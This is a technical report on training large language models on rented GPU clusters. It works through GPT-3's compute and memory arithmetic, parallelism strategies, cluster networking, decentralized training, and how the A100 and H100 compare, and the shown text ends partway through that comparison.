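# Training GPT-scale models on rented GPU clusters: cloud providers, the move from Nvidia's A100 to the H100, and the governance of concentrated compute

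## What training a GPT-scale model involves

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Training one means running an enormous number of arithmetic operations over an enormous body of text, on thousands of specialized chips wired together to work as one machine. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing in AI.

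Most of the chips are GPUs (graphics processing units) from the American company Nvidia. Starting in 2022, the industry moved from Nvidia's A100 to its successor, the H100, which changed how long training took and what it cost. A few companies hold most of the hardware, so researchers and governments have considered overseeing AI development through those companies.

OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, is the worked example here. It is old and small by 2026 standards, but OpenAI published the numbers needed to follow the whole calculation.

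### Layers, tokens and training steps

GPT-3 is a transformer, the design behind nearly every large language model since. Software first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and GPT-3 turns each token into a list of 12,288 numbers. These lists then pass through 96 layers in sequence. Almost all the computation in a layer is multiplying the lists by large tables of numbers, called matrices. The entries in these matrices are the model's parameters, and training is the search for good values for them.

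*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) itemizes the multiplications. If each token is represented by a list of d numbers, each layer has four d × d matrices for attention, the operation that brings in information from earlier tokens. Each layer also has a feedforward block, with one matrix that expands the list to 4d numbers and another that shrinks it back to d. The attention matrices have 4d² parameters and the feedforward matrices have 8d², for a total of 12d² per layer. GPT-3 has 96 layers and a d of 12,288, so its layers have 12 × 96 × 12,288² = 173.9 billion parameters. The tables that turn tokens into lists bring the total to 174.6 billion, which the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), uses in its own calculation and rounds to 175 billion elsewhere.

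Training proceeds in steps, each of which processes one batch of text. At full size, a GPT-3 batch held 3.2 million tokens, or about 1,560 passages of 2,048 tokens each. In the forward pass, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position, and the software computes the loss, a score of how far those probabilities fall from the real text. The backward pass works from the last layer to the first to calculate how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. The update then shifts each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. At 3.2 million tokens a step, 300 billion tokens take about 94,000 steps (slightly more in practice, because the batch started at 32,000 tokens and grew). Each step starts from the parameters that the previous step produced, so a developer cannot run different steps on different machines at the same time.

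GPUs suit this work because they have thousands of small arithmetic units that run at the same time. Reading numbers from memory is slow compared with multiplying them, so these units can sit idle waiting for data. Large matrices reduce the waiting because each number is used in many operations. Multiplying an N × P matrix by a P × M matrix takes 2NPM operations but involves only NP + PM input numbers. For two square matrices with 12,288 rows, that is 3.7 trillion operations on 302 million numbers, or about 12,000 operations for every number read. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives this as a large part of the reason designers favor architectures dominated by matrix multiplication. Google designs its own chip, the TPU, for the same arithmetic, and the word "accelerator" covers both GPUs and TPUs.

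### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. FLOP/s, with the stroke, is a speed: operations per second. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, a simple rule gives the total:

C ≈ 6ND

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token in one training step. In the forward pass, the chip multiplies the parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum. This counts as two operations, and Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* notes that chip makers count the same way in their specifications.

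The backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward pass because it computes two gradients for each layer. Consider a layer that computes Y = XW, where X is the input and W is the parameters, and let L be the loss. Updating the layer requires the gradient for the parameters, Xᵀ(∂L/∂Y). Continuing to the previous layer requires the gradient for the input, (∂L/∂Y)Wᵀ. Each gradient is a matrix multiplication of the same size as the one in the forward pass, so each takes two operations per parameter per token. Together with the two operations in the forward pass, this brings the total to six per parameter per token.

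For GPT-3, the rule gives 6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Brown and colleagues report 3.14 × 10²³, and the difference comes from rounding the parameter count.

The rule is an approximation. It leaves out the part of attention that compares tokens with one another, which takes more compute as the passage gets longer. For GPT-3, these comparisons make up only about 1.4 percent of the total, by Kaplan and colleagues' formula. In a typical model, however, they take as much compute as everything else combined once the passage has eight times as many tokens as there are numbers in the list representing each token, according to How To Scale Your Model. For a list of 8,000 numbers, that is around 64,000 tokens.

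The formula also needs adjusting for mixture-of-experts models, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Their layers contain many alternative blocks of parameters but send each token through only a few of them. Epoch AI advises counting only the parameters used for a given token. Entering all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters would give a result that is far too high.

Outsiders have to estimate the training compute of most later models. Epoch AI puts GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 30 to 160 times GPT-3's total. A fivefold range is normal for such estimates.

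### From operations to time

The open-source research group EleutherAI also expresses the same quantity as the hardware's combined speed multiplied by the running time, so dividing the number of operations by the speed gives the time. Nvidia rates the A100 at a peak of 312 trillion (3.12 × 10¹⁴) FLOP/s. At that speed, one A100 would need about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to perform the 3.15 × 10²³ operations required to train GPT-3.

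That peak applies to one number format, BF16, which stores each value in 16 bits. A newer format, FP8, uses 8 bits, which makes arithmetic faster but less precise. A quoted chip speed is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which format it refers to.

Real runs also fall well short of the peak rate, partly because chips wait for data from memory and from other chips. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results after the forward pass and recompute them during the backward pass, and the 6ND count does not include this repeated work. Model FLOP utilization, or MFU, is the share of the peak rate that goes into operations the model requires. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes an MFU between 15 and 35 percent for the main stage of training on the H800, a variant of the H100 with slower links between chips.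 Even at 35 percent, the run that would take 32 years on one A100 at its peak rate would take 91.

### Training, experiments and inference

The figure of 3.15 × 10²³ covers only the run that produced GPT-3, and developers also do a great deal of other computing. Brown and colleagues trained seven smaller versions too, partly to test whether performance improved smoothly with size. By their figures, those seven together took about 14 percent as much compute as the large model. They had good reason to experiment on smaller models first. The full run was too expensive to repeat, even after a bug in their data filtering left some test questions in the training text.

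Since then, experiments have come to use more computing than the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024 and another $1.8 billion on running finished models for users, known as inference. About a tenth of the $5 billion paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went to trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released. The totals come from press reports on documents that OpenAI prepared for investors in September 2024, so they include a projection for the last quarter. They also depend on a guess about how OpenAI spread its research costs over several years.

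One company in one year is limited evidence, but Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese developers that had to disclose their spending when they went public. Final runs took an estimated 22.6 percent of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for its Hailuo video models, and excluding those models lowers it to about 12 percent. The final run's share of actual operations is probably somewhat higher than its share of spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, as jobs fail and machines sit idle between trials.

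In policy discussions, compute thresholds and cost figures for frontier models often refer only to the final training run. A developer's total compute and spending can be several times larger.

Inference takes 2N operations per token instead of the 6N needed for training, because it requires only the forward pass. For GPT-3 that is 350 billion FLOP per token. But inference continues for as long as people use the model. Once GPT-3 had processed 900 billion tokens for its users, three times the number in its training, inference had taken as many operations as the training run. OpenAI serves around a billion people, and Epoch AI estimates that the company's computing in 2025 was split roughly evenly between inference and R&D.

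Training and inference have also become harder to separate. In reinforcement learning, now a standard later stage of training, a model produces many attempts at a task, which is inference, and the software then adjusts the parameters to favor the successful ones. In Nvidia's submission to a reinforcement-learning test in MLPerf, an industry benchmark, its systems ran software written for inference as part of the training job (Nvidia, 2026).

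Developers use the same chips to serve customers, try out ideas and train the next model. Buck's *Microsoft Azure Unveils World's First NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Supercomputing Cluster for OpenAI* describes a cluster of more than 4,600 Nvidia GPUs that Microsoft built for OpenAI's inference, and recommends the same design for training. A developer short of chips has to choose between these uses. Outsiders can't tell how much training a developer does just from how many chips it has.

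### Clusters and their owners

A training cluster is a large number of nodes networked together so that they can work on one training run. Each node is a server that usually holds eight GPUs. The links that carry data between GPUs are called the interconnect. Within a node, Nvidia's NVLink connects the GPUs directly. Between nodes, data travels more slowly, over a network such as InfiniBand or high-speed Ethernet.

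Training software splits the model and each batch across GPUs, so the servers must exchange data constantly, which most jobs in an ordinary data center do not require. The A100 servers that Microsoft announced for rent in 2020, for example, each had eight GPUs joined by NVLink. Each GPU also had its own InfiniBand connection of 200 gigabits per second to the rest of the cluster, for a total of 1.6 terabits per second per server. Customers could rent anything from one server to several hundred.

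A cloud provider is a company that rents out this kind of computing. Hyperscalers are the largest owners of data centers, which in this report means Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Most of them rent to others, while Google and Meta also develop leading models on their own hardware. A specialist GPU cloud, or neocloud, is a newer kind of company that mainly rents out accelerators; CoreWeave is the best-known example. Developers outside the United States also rent. MiniMax, for instance, does all its research and development on cloud services.

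### The chips, from the V100 to late 2026

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s, the Nvidia GPUs that preceded the A100, in a cluster that Microsoft provided. Nvidia released the A100 in 2020 and the H100, which added hardware for FP8 arithmetic, in 2022.

The A100 and H100 are both old chips now, though the H100's generation, Hopper, stayed in use for frontier models for a long time. According to Eassa's *As AI Grows More Complex, Model Builders Rely on NVIDIA*, OpenAI trained and deployed GPT-5.2, released in late 2025, on Hopper systems and the newer GB200 NVL72. The NVL72 connects 72 GPUs by NVLink in one rack, up from eight in the older node.

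By November 2026 Nvidia was deploying a newer chip still, the GB300, in very large clusters, and it used 10,240 of them for a single benchmark result. The GB300's successor, Vera Rubin, had begun shipping. Racks were already running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud Nebius, according to TMTPost's *英伟达称Vera Rubin NVL72已开始出货，创公司史上最快产品爬坡纪录*, a Chinese news report on Nvidia's quarterly results. Google trains its Gemini models on its own TPUs, now in their eighth generation. It has nearly 100 outside customers for them, including other frontier developers, according to Vahdat (2026) in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*.

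In a training test with DeepSeek-V3, Nvidia measured 1,648 trillion FLOP/s per GB300. That is more than five times the A100's theoretical peak, although lower-precision arithmetic probably accounts for part of the gain. At the measured rate, a single GB300 would still need about six years to train GPT-3.

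## Calculations of why one model needs a connected cluster

A single GB300 would take about six years to train GPT-3, so a developer needs many chips. The number of chips needed doesn't alone explain why they have to share a network. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, once had more combined speed than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). It ran on scattered computers that each worked on a separate piece of the problem.

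Training a large language model doesn't divide up that way, because one GPU can't hold the model while it trains and every step needs the result of the previous one. GPT-3 is small enough that we can calculate the size of both problems.

### Memory

At 2 bytes each, GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up 350 GB, more than four A100s can hold. Training takes several times as much. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, counted what a GPU has to store for each parameter when it trains in 16-bit arithmetic with Adam, a popular optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters):

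- 2 bytes for the parameter
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the parameter, to which the software applies the updates
- 4 bytes for a running average of past gradients
- 4 bytes for a running measure of how much the gradients vary

That makes 16 bytes per parameter, or 2.8 TB for GPT-3, which would fill 35 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. The first A100 servers that Microsoft rented out had 40 GB GPUs, so it would have filled 70 of those.

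The 2.8 TB doesn't include activations, the intermediate results that the forward pass saves for the backward pass. Rajbhandari and colleagues report that GPT-2, with only 1.5 billion parameters, needs about 60 GB for activations when trained on a batch of 32 passages of about a thousand tokens each. Storing only some of the activations and recomputing the rest reduces this to about 8 GB.

Software can keep part of this data in the server's ordinary memory and swap it in when the GPU needs it, but one GPU would still have to do all the arithmetic. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* that training GPT-3 would take about 288 years on one V100.

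So a developer has to spread both the model and the work over many GPUs. Large runs combine three main ways of doing this. The example below uses 1,024 A100s, divided into 16 groups of 64. Each group holds one copy of GPT-3, with 44 GB of the 2.8 TB on each GPU.

### Data parallelism: many copies of the model

In data parallelism, each copy of the model processes a different part of the batch. With a batch of 1,536 passages and 16 copies, each copy gets 96 passages and computes gradients from them. The copies then average their gradients, and all make the same update. Without the averaging, the copies would become 16 different models after the first step, each learning from a sixteenth of the text.

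The averaging operation is an all-reduce, in which each GPU contributes a set of numbers and receives the total across all GPUs. A common method arranges n GPUs in a ring. Each GPU holds gradients for the same slice of the model and splits them into n chunks.

1. Each GPU sends one chunk to its neighbor, which adds its own numbers to it and passes the sum on in the next round. After n − 1 rounds, each GPU holds one chunk that includes everyone's contribution.
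2. The GPUs pass the finished chunks around the ring for another n − 1 rounds, until each has all of them.

Each GPU sends 1/n of the data in every round, for a total of 2(n − 1)/n times the size of its gradients. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) gives this figure for the method. As the ring grows, the factor rises toward 2 and then hardly changes.

In the example, each GPU holds a 64th of the model, so it has 5.5 GB of 16-bit gradients. With many copies of the model, each GPU sends about 11 GB per synchronization (10.3 GB with 16 copies). Sending 11 GB takes 0.44 seconds at 200 gigabits per second and 0.22 seconds at 400 gigabits per second.

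Those times are short compared with the rest of the step. A GPT-3 step on 1,024 A100s takes about 31 seconds, based on the training time Narayanan and colleagues estimated. Data parallelism needs a good network but uses it only once per step.

Batch size also limits data parallelism. A batch of 1,536 passages can be split across at most 1,536 copies of the model, and OpenAI used roughly 10,000 GPUs for GPT-3, according to Narayanan and colleagues. Data parallelism alone could not have kept those GPUs busy, even if each one could have held the whole model.

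### Pipeline parallelism: different layers on different servers

Pipeline parallelism divides the model by layers. GPT-3's 96 layers make eight stages of 12, each on its own server. The first server runs a passage through its 12 layers, sends the output to the second and starts on the next passage. The gradients later pass through the servers in reverse order.

Servers at the far end of the pipeline have nothing to do until the first passage reaches them, and servers at the front run out of work before the last gradients come back. With p stages and m microbatches (the small portions of the batch that move through the pipeline, here one passage each), the idle time divided by the useful computing time is

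(p − 1)/m

In the example this ratio is 7/96, or about 7 percent. It rises as a developer adds GPUs, because the batch is divided among more copies of the model. On 6,144 GPUs there would be 96 copies with 16 passages each, and the ratio would be 7/16, or 44 percent. Narayanan and colleagues reduced the idle time by giving each server several separate groups of layers instead of one block. With v groups the ratio falls by a factor of v, but the servers exchange v times as much data.

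The messages are small. For each 2,048-token passage, a stage sends 12,288 numbers per token, or about 50 MB in total. At 200 gigabits per second, that takes 2 milliseconds.

### Tensor parallelism: one layer across several GPUs

Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer across GPUs. It became established for language models with *Megatron-LM* (2019), which used it to train an 8.3-billion-parameter model on 512 GPUs. In the feedforward block, each of eight GPUs holds an eighth of the columns of the first matrix and the matching eighth of the rows of the second. Each GPU can run its input through both pieces without data from the others, but the result is a partial sum. The block's output is the total over all eight GPUs, which they compute with an all-reduce. The attention block splits in a similar way and needs another all-reduce.

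Each layer needs two all-reduces in the forward pass and two in the backward pass for every microbatch. The GPUs can't start the next operation until each all-reduce finishes. By Narayanan and colleagues' formula, each GPU in the example sends about 350 MB per layer for each microbatch. Over 12 layers and 96 microbatches, it sends about 406 GB per training step.

| | What a GPU sends | How often | Data per GPU per step | Link |
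|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Gradients | Once per step | 10 GB | Between servers |
| Pipeline parallelism | Outputs of a stage, and their gradients | Twice per microbatch | 10 GB | Between servers |
| Tensor parallelism | Partial sums inside a layer | Four times per layer per microbatch | 406 GB | Inside a server |

Over a 200-gigabit link, 406 GB would take 16 seconds, about half of the 31-second step. The NVLink connections inside a server are much faster. Microsoft lists 3.6 TB per second between the two halves of its eight-GPU H100 server. That is 900 GB per second for each GPU, counting both directions, or 450 GB per second each way. The same GPU can send 50 GB per second to other servers. The 406 GB would take about 0.9 seconds over NVLink and 8 seconds over the network.

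Experiments support these calculations. Rajbhandari and colleagues ran a 40-billion-parameter model with each layer split across two servers, and each V100 reached about 5 trillion FLOP/s, less than 5 percent of its peak. Narayanan and colleagues tried different ways of splitting a 162-billion-parameter model across 64 A100s. The best used tensor parallelism across the eight GPUs in each server and pipeline parallelism between servers.

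### Sharded data parallelism and experts

In ordinary data parallelism, all 16 copies store the same optimizer data, which wastes memory. ZeRO, the method from Rajbhandari and colleagues, stores only a share of it on each GPU. The full version also splits up the gradients and parameters, and GPUs collect a layer's parameters from one another just before they need them. A trillion-parameter model then takes 16 GB on each of 1,024 GPUs, not counting activations. The full version requires 50 percent more communication than ordinary data parallelism, because the GPUs add up the gradients and also collect the parameters twice, once for the forward pass and once for the backward pass.

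Sharding looks like a way to do without the other two methods, but Narayanan and colleagues tested it on GPT-3 and found that it depended heavily on the network. On 384 A100s, they estimated that training would take 90 days with sharding alone and 84 with their combined method. On 1,536 GPUs, the combined method needed 23 days and sharding needed 74, no better than on 768. Part of the slowdown came from smaller microbatches, which use each GPU less efficiently. Most of the team worked at Nvidia on the combined method, and they tested sharding without tensor parallelism, although the two can be used together.

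Mixture-of-experts models add expert parallelism, which puts different blocks of parameters on different GPUs. Each token must go to the GPUs that hold the blocks selected for it, and the results must return. *RAPID-LLM* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2025) lists this as an all-to-all exchange, in which any GPU may need to send data to any other, during both the forward and backward passes. The amount of data sent depends on which blocks are selected for each token, so it changes from batch to batch.

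Large runs use several of these methods together. For the last stage of training Llama 3.1, a 405-billion-parameter model, Meta arranged 16,384 H100s with eight-way tensor parallelism, 16 pipeline stages and eight copies of the model. It also divided each very long passage among 16 groups of GPUs. (8 × 16 × 8 × 16 = 16,384.)

### The network in a rented cluster

Microsoft's H100 servers double the network rate of its A100 servers, to 400 gigabits per second for each GPU, or 3.2 terabits per second per server. In the GPT-3 example, this cuts synchronization time from 0.44 to 0.22 seconds. The H100 also computes faster, so some of the extra network speed only keeps communication from taking up a larger share of each training step.

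Servers can use the full speed of their links only if the switches between them have enough capacity. Microsoft connects its H100 servers in a non-blocking fat-tree. Servers plug into a first layer of switches, which connect to a second layer and, in large clusters, a third. Each layer has as much capacity going up as coming down, so half the servers can send to the other half at full speed. Designers of ordinary data centers often save money by providing less capacity in the higher layers.

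*An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* (Yoshizawa, 2026) describes fat-trees as the standard design for AI clusters. Nvidia's newer NVL72 racks still use a fat-tree between racks, but the fast links inside each rack connect 72 GPUs instead of eight, at 1.8 TB per second per GPU. Tensor and expert parallelism can therefore spread across many more GPUs before they need the slower network.

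Google connects its TPUs in a torus rather than a fat-tree, with direct links between each chip and its neighbors in each dimension. McClure, Wilson and colleagues (2026) compared the two designs mathematically in *On Topology's Role in ML Training Performance*. At larger scales, the fat-tree finished all-reduces and all-to-all exchanges sooner. The torus was faster at collecting pieces of data from every chip, mainly because each chip in a three-dimensional torus has six links, while each chip in the fat-tree they modeled has one. Developers have trained leading models on both designs.

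### The Megatron-LM measurements

Narayanan and colleagues tested data, pipeline and tensor parallelism together on Selene, an Nvidia supercomputer. Each server had eight 80 GB A100s, and each GPU had its own 200-gigabit InfiniBand link, the same rate per GPU as in Azure's A100 servers. About 850 switches connected the servers in a three-layer fat-tree.

They increased the size of the model along with the number of GPUs and measured the speed of complete training steps, including data loading and communication. The share of peak speed rose slightly as the cluster grew:

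| Parameters | GPUs | Tensor × pipeline split | Trillion FLOP/s per GPU | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 32 | 1 × 1 | 137 | 44% |
| 18.4 billion | 256 | 8 × 1 | 135 | 43% |
| 145.6 billion | 1,536 | 8 × 8 | 148 | 47% |
| 1,008 billion | 3,072 | 8 × 64 | 163 | 52% |

The gain in efficiency came from larger models, whose larger matrices GPUs handle better, and from larger batches, rather than from adding GPUs. With GPT-3 and its batch size held fixed, going from 384 to 1,536 GPUs lowered the speed per GPU from 153 to 141 trillion FLOP/s. That 8 percent loss is small for a job using four times as many GPUs.

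For the trillion-parameter model, exchanging gradients between copies of the model used an effective 12.9 TB per second across the middle of the network, and the pipeline used another 0.9 TB per second.

For GPT-3 on 1,024 A100s, they measured 140 trillion FLOP/s per GPU and estimated a training time of 34 days. Their formula is

time ≈ 8TP/(nX)

where T is the number of training tokens, P the number of parameters, n the number of GPUs and X the measured speed of each. With 300 billion tokens and 175 billion parameters, the top line is 4.2 × 10²³ operations. Dividing by 1,024 × 140 trillion gives 2.9 million seconds, or 34 days.

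The usual count is 6 operations per parameter per token, 2 for the forward pass and 4 for the backward pass. At that count, training would take 25 days. Recomputing activations requires a second forward pass, which adds 2 operations and brings the total to 8.

Recomputation can still save time overall. In a test with a 145-billion-parameter model, it cut training speed by up to a third at small batch sizes. But it also freed enough memory for larger batches, which leave the pipeline idle less of the time, and its best speed was up to twice the best speed without it.

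Narayanan and colleagues' 52 percent efficiency figure includes the repeated work, while MFU counts only the operations that the model requires. Multiplying their figures by 6/8 gives an MFU of about 39 percent for the trillion-parameter model and 34 percent for GPT-3 on 1,024 GPUs. Comparing the 52 percent with a later run's MFU would make the older system look more efficient than it was.

Even with fast links, a cluster can't grow without limit. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that, with the technology of the time, a three-month training run could not efficiently exceed about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because moving data would take longer than computing. That is more than 60,000 times GPT-3's training compute.

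### Could slow links be enough?

All of this assumes that the copies synchronize at every step, which makes ordinary internet connections far too slow. Epoch AI calculated that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 over home connections that upload at 60 megabits per second would take about 5,000 years, with each synchronization taking about eight days.

But the copies don't have to synchronize after every step. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site separately trains its own full copy of the model for many steps. The sites then average their changes, and a second optimizer applies the average to the shared model. Synchronizing every 500 steps cuts the traffic by a factor of 500. Later versions also shrink each number they send to 4 bits and synchronize the model a piece at a time while training continues.

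Suppose several sites each have 1,024 A100s and train GPT-3 together. If they exchanged 350 GB of gradients at every 31-second step, each site would need to send at least 90 gigabits per second. Exchanging 4-bit updates every 100 steps instead would reduce this to about 0.23 gigabits per second, which is slower than many office connections.

In the most convincing test so far, Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that training ran more than 20 times faster than it would have with conventional synchronization on those links. The accompanying paper, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), compares the method with standard training on models of up to 9 billion parameters. A 5-billion-parameter model trained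 on a trillion tokens across eight separate groups of chips averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 for the standard method.

These are small models by current standards. By the 6ND rule, the 5-billion-parameter run used 3 × 10²² FLOP, a tenth of GPT-3's total.

Runs over the public internet have become larger than that. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that volunteers trained together, joining and leaving as they liked. Training it on about 1.1 trillion tokens took roughly 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, one and a half times as much as GPT-3. Its scores were broadly similar to those of conventionally trained models of its size, though according to *ImportAI 449* (2026) it would have been more impressive in 2023 or 2024.

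TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos' Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* reports that a later run trained a larger model, with 100 billion parameters, on 48 A100s in five data centers, and calls it the largest decentralized run ever announced. The site covers the cryptocurrency network behind the project, so it is not a neutral source. Parameter count is also a poor measure of a run's size. Even at their peak rate, 48 A100s would need eight months to do as much computing as GPT-3's training took.

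In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet-based training runs had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousand times less than xAI's frontier model Grok 4. Covenant-72B falls within that range. The fastest active internet-based network was about 300 times slower than a leading data center. The compute used in internet-based runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, internet-based runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubted that volunteer networks could gather enough chips.

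Quality may also suffer. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, a 2026 paper, treats the decline in the combined update as workers communicate less often as the method's central limitation. Epoch AI, using measurements by Charles and colleagues, estimates that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the training compute. If that trend held up to 10,000 sites, the same result would take six times as much compute. Google's newer tests found almost no loss with eight groups, but benchmark averages vary by a few tenths of a point and could miss a small loss.

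Large companies can run their own fiber between data centers instead of relying on the public internet. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) simulated a 1,000-kilometer link and found that one wavelength of light could carry 158 billion update values per second at 5 bits each. At that rate, sending an update to all of GPT-3's parameters would take just over a second. The 5-bit figure comes from a model with only 22,000 parameters, and Reddy notes that nobody has measured how much precision a language model needs late in training. But even at 16 bits per value, the transfer would take less than four seconds.

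For a company with several large data centers, bandwidth between them is mostly a matter of cost. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt training run across about a dozen sites, though Epoch AI expects developers to build larger single sites first. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes training across a few company sites from training among volunteers; the two raise different problems for regulators.

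DiLoCo and Covenant-72B both need connected GPUs. DiLoCo replaces the slowest and least frequent exchange, the one between copies of the model, but each copy still has to fit in GPU memory. Training 72 billion parameters takes about 1.15 TB of memory, at 16 bytes per parameter. Each of Covenant-72B's roughly 20 participants had a server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, which is a small cluster.

Some groups split a single copy of a model over the internet, using pipeline parallelism. This gets easier with larger models, because doubling the length of the list of numbers that represents each token doubles the data sent between stages but quadruples the arithmetic within them. Pluralis Research has trained models of about 8 billion parameters this way, compressing the messages up to a hundredfold, but nobody has shown that the method works near frontier scale.

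### What these calculations leave out

Dividing the amount of data by the speed of the link gives the transfer time when nothing else is using the network. Real software hides some of that time by sending data while the GPUs compute. But each message also adds a short delay, and several kinds of traffic compete for the same links. McClure and colleagues leave queuing out of their model.

Congestion also depends on how the job is laid out across the servers. In an example from Karfakis and colleagues, one damaged link between servers slows the whole job if the pipeline runs through it, but has little effect in a layout where most of the traffic goes around it. Their simulator includes such effects, and its predictions were still off by 10 percent on average across 124 test cases.

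Slow chips, or stragglers, cause another loss, because when every GPU has to contribute to a sum, all of them wait for the slowest. Douillard, Rush and colleagues combined two generations of TPUs in one run, with the slowest group 18 percent behind the fastest, and added some random variation in speed. When every group had to send its results before each update, only 84 percent of the chips' time was spent on useful work. Updating with whichever groups were ready raised this to 100 percent, but the model's average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. A short grace period for late groups brought the score back to 37.0 with no loss of time.

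The 34-day estimate for GPT-3 also assumes that nothing breaks. If each chip fails independently, a cluster of n chips fails n times as often as one chip. In their simulations, Douillard, Rush and colleagues assume one failure per chip per year, a rate they call aggressive. At that rate, 1,024 GPUs would have a failure every eight and a half hours, or about 95 during the run. Meta had fewer interruptions per GPU with Llama 3.1. Yoshizawa cites 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, or about one per GPU every six years. At Meta's rate, the GPT-3 run would stop about 16 times, and each time the developer would have to find the fault, reload the last saved copy of the model and repeat the steps since then.

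## Design and specifications of the A100 and the H100

In BF16, the H100's peak arithmetic rate is about 3.2 times the A100's. In FP8, which the A100 does not support, the H100 reaches 6.3 times the A100's BF16 rate. The H100's memory has only 1.6 times the bandwidth of the A100's and no more capacity. How much a developer gained from switching therefore depended on which limit a training job reached first.

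### The two chips side by side

The table compares the SXM versions of the chips, which are used in eight-GPU training servers. The A100 figures come from a datasheet (Nvidia, 2021) and the H100 figures from Nvidia's product page.

| | A100 (80 GB) | H100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense BF16, trillion FLOP/s | 312 | 990 | 3.2 |
| Dense FP8, trillion FLOP/s | none | 1,979 | 6.3 (against A100 BF16) |
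| Memory | 80 GB | 80 GB | 1 |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.04 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 1.6 |
| NVLink, both directions together | 600 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 1.5 |
| Maximum power | 400 W | 700 W | 1.75 |

Per watt, the H100 does about 1.8 times as much BF16 arithmetic.

Specifications vary between versions of both chips. The first A100 had 40 GB of memory and 1.56 TB/s of bandwidth. When Nvidia announced that the H100 nearly doubled memory bandwidth, it was comparing a preliminary H100 figure of 3 TB/s with this older A100. The H100's final bandwidth is 1.6 times that of the 80 GB A100.

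Nvidia (2022) attributes the H100's gain in arithmetic speed to four factors. A GPU consists of many copies of one processing unit, each with four tensor cores, which are circuits that multiply small matrices. The H100 has 132 of these units and the A100 has 108, a factor of 1.22. Each H100 unit does twice as many operations per clock tick, and the clock runs about 1.3 times as fast. Together, these three factors make the H100 3.2 times as fast. Using FP8 doubles the rate again, for a total gain of 6.3 times, which Nvidia rounds to 6.

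Nvidia calculates the peak rates from the boost clock, a chip's top rated speed. The A100 has 108 units that each do 2,048 operations per clock cycle, which at its boost clock of 1.41 GHz comes to 312 trillion FLOP/s. A chip that slows down to stay within its power limit can't reach the peak, however good the software is.

All the rates in the table are dense rates, which count every multiplication in a matrix. Both chips also support structured sparsity, which doubles the peak rate by skipping zeros that fall in a regular pattern. It mainly helps inference, because developers can set some of a finished model's parameters to zero with little loss of accuracy. Large training runs normally use dense matrices.

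Nvidia's A100 datasheet lists both the dense and sparse BF16 rates, 312 and 624 teraflops. Its H100 page lists only the sparse rates, 1,979 teraflops for BF16 and 3,958 for FP8, marked with an asterisk. According to a footnote in an early H100 datasheet, Nvidia (2024), the rates are half as high without sparsity. A reader who compares the first BF16 rate in each document could conclude that BF16 arithmetic became six times faster, which is double the real gain.

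Some estimates of training time also use the sparse rate. *GPU fabrics for GenAI workloads* (2023), an article from the Asia-Pacific internet registry APNIC, calculates that 3,710 A100s could train GPT-3 in a week. It assumes 30 percent utilization of the sparse rate of 624 trillion FLOP/s, or 187 trillion per GPU. Narayanan and colleagues measured 140 trillion, and at that speed it would take about 5,000 GPUs to finish in a week. The choice of figure can also have legal consequences, since US export rules set limits based on chip performance.

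### Arithmetic and memory bandwidth

Dividing a chip's arithmetic rate by its memory bandwidth gives the number of operations it can do in the time it takes to read one byte:

- A100: 312 / 2.04 = 153 FLOP per byte
- H100: 990 / 3.35 = 295 FLOP per byte

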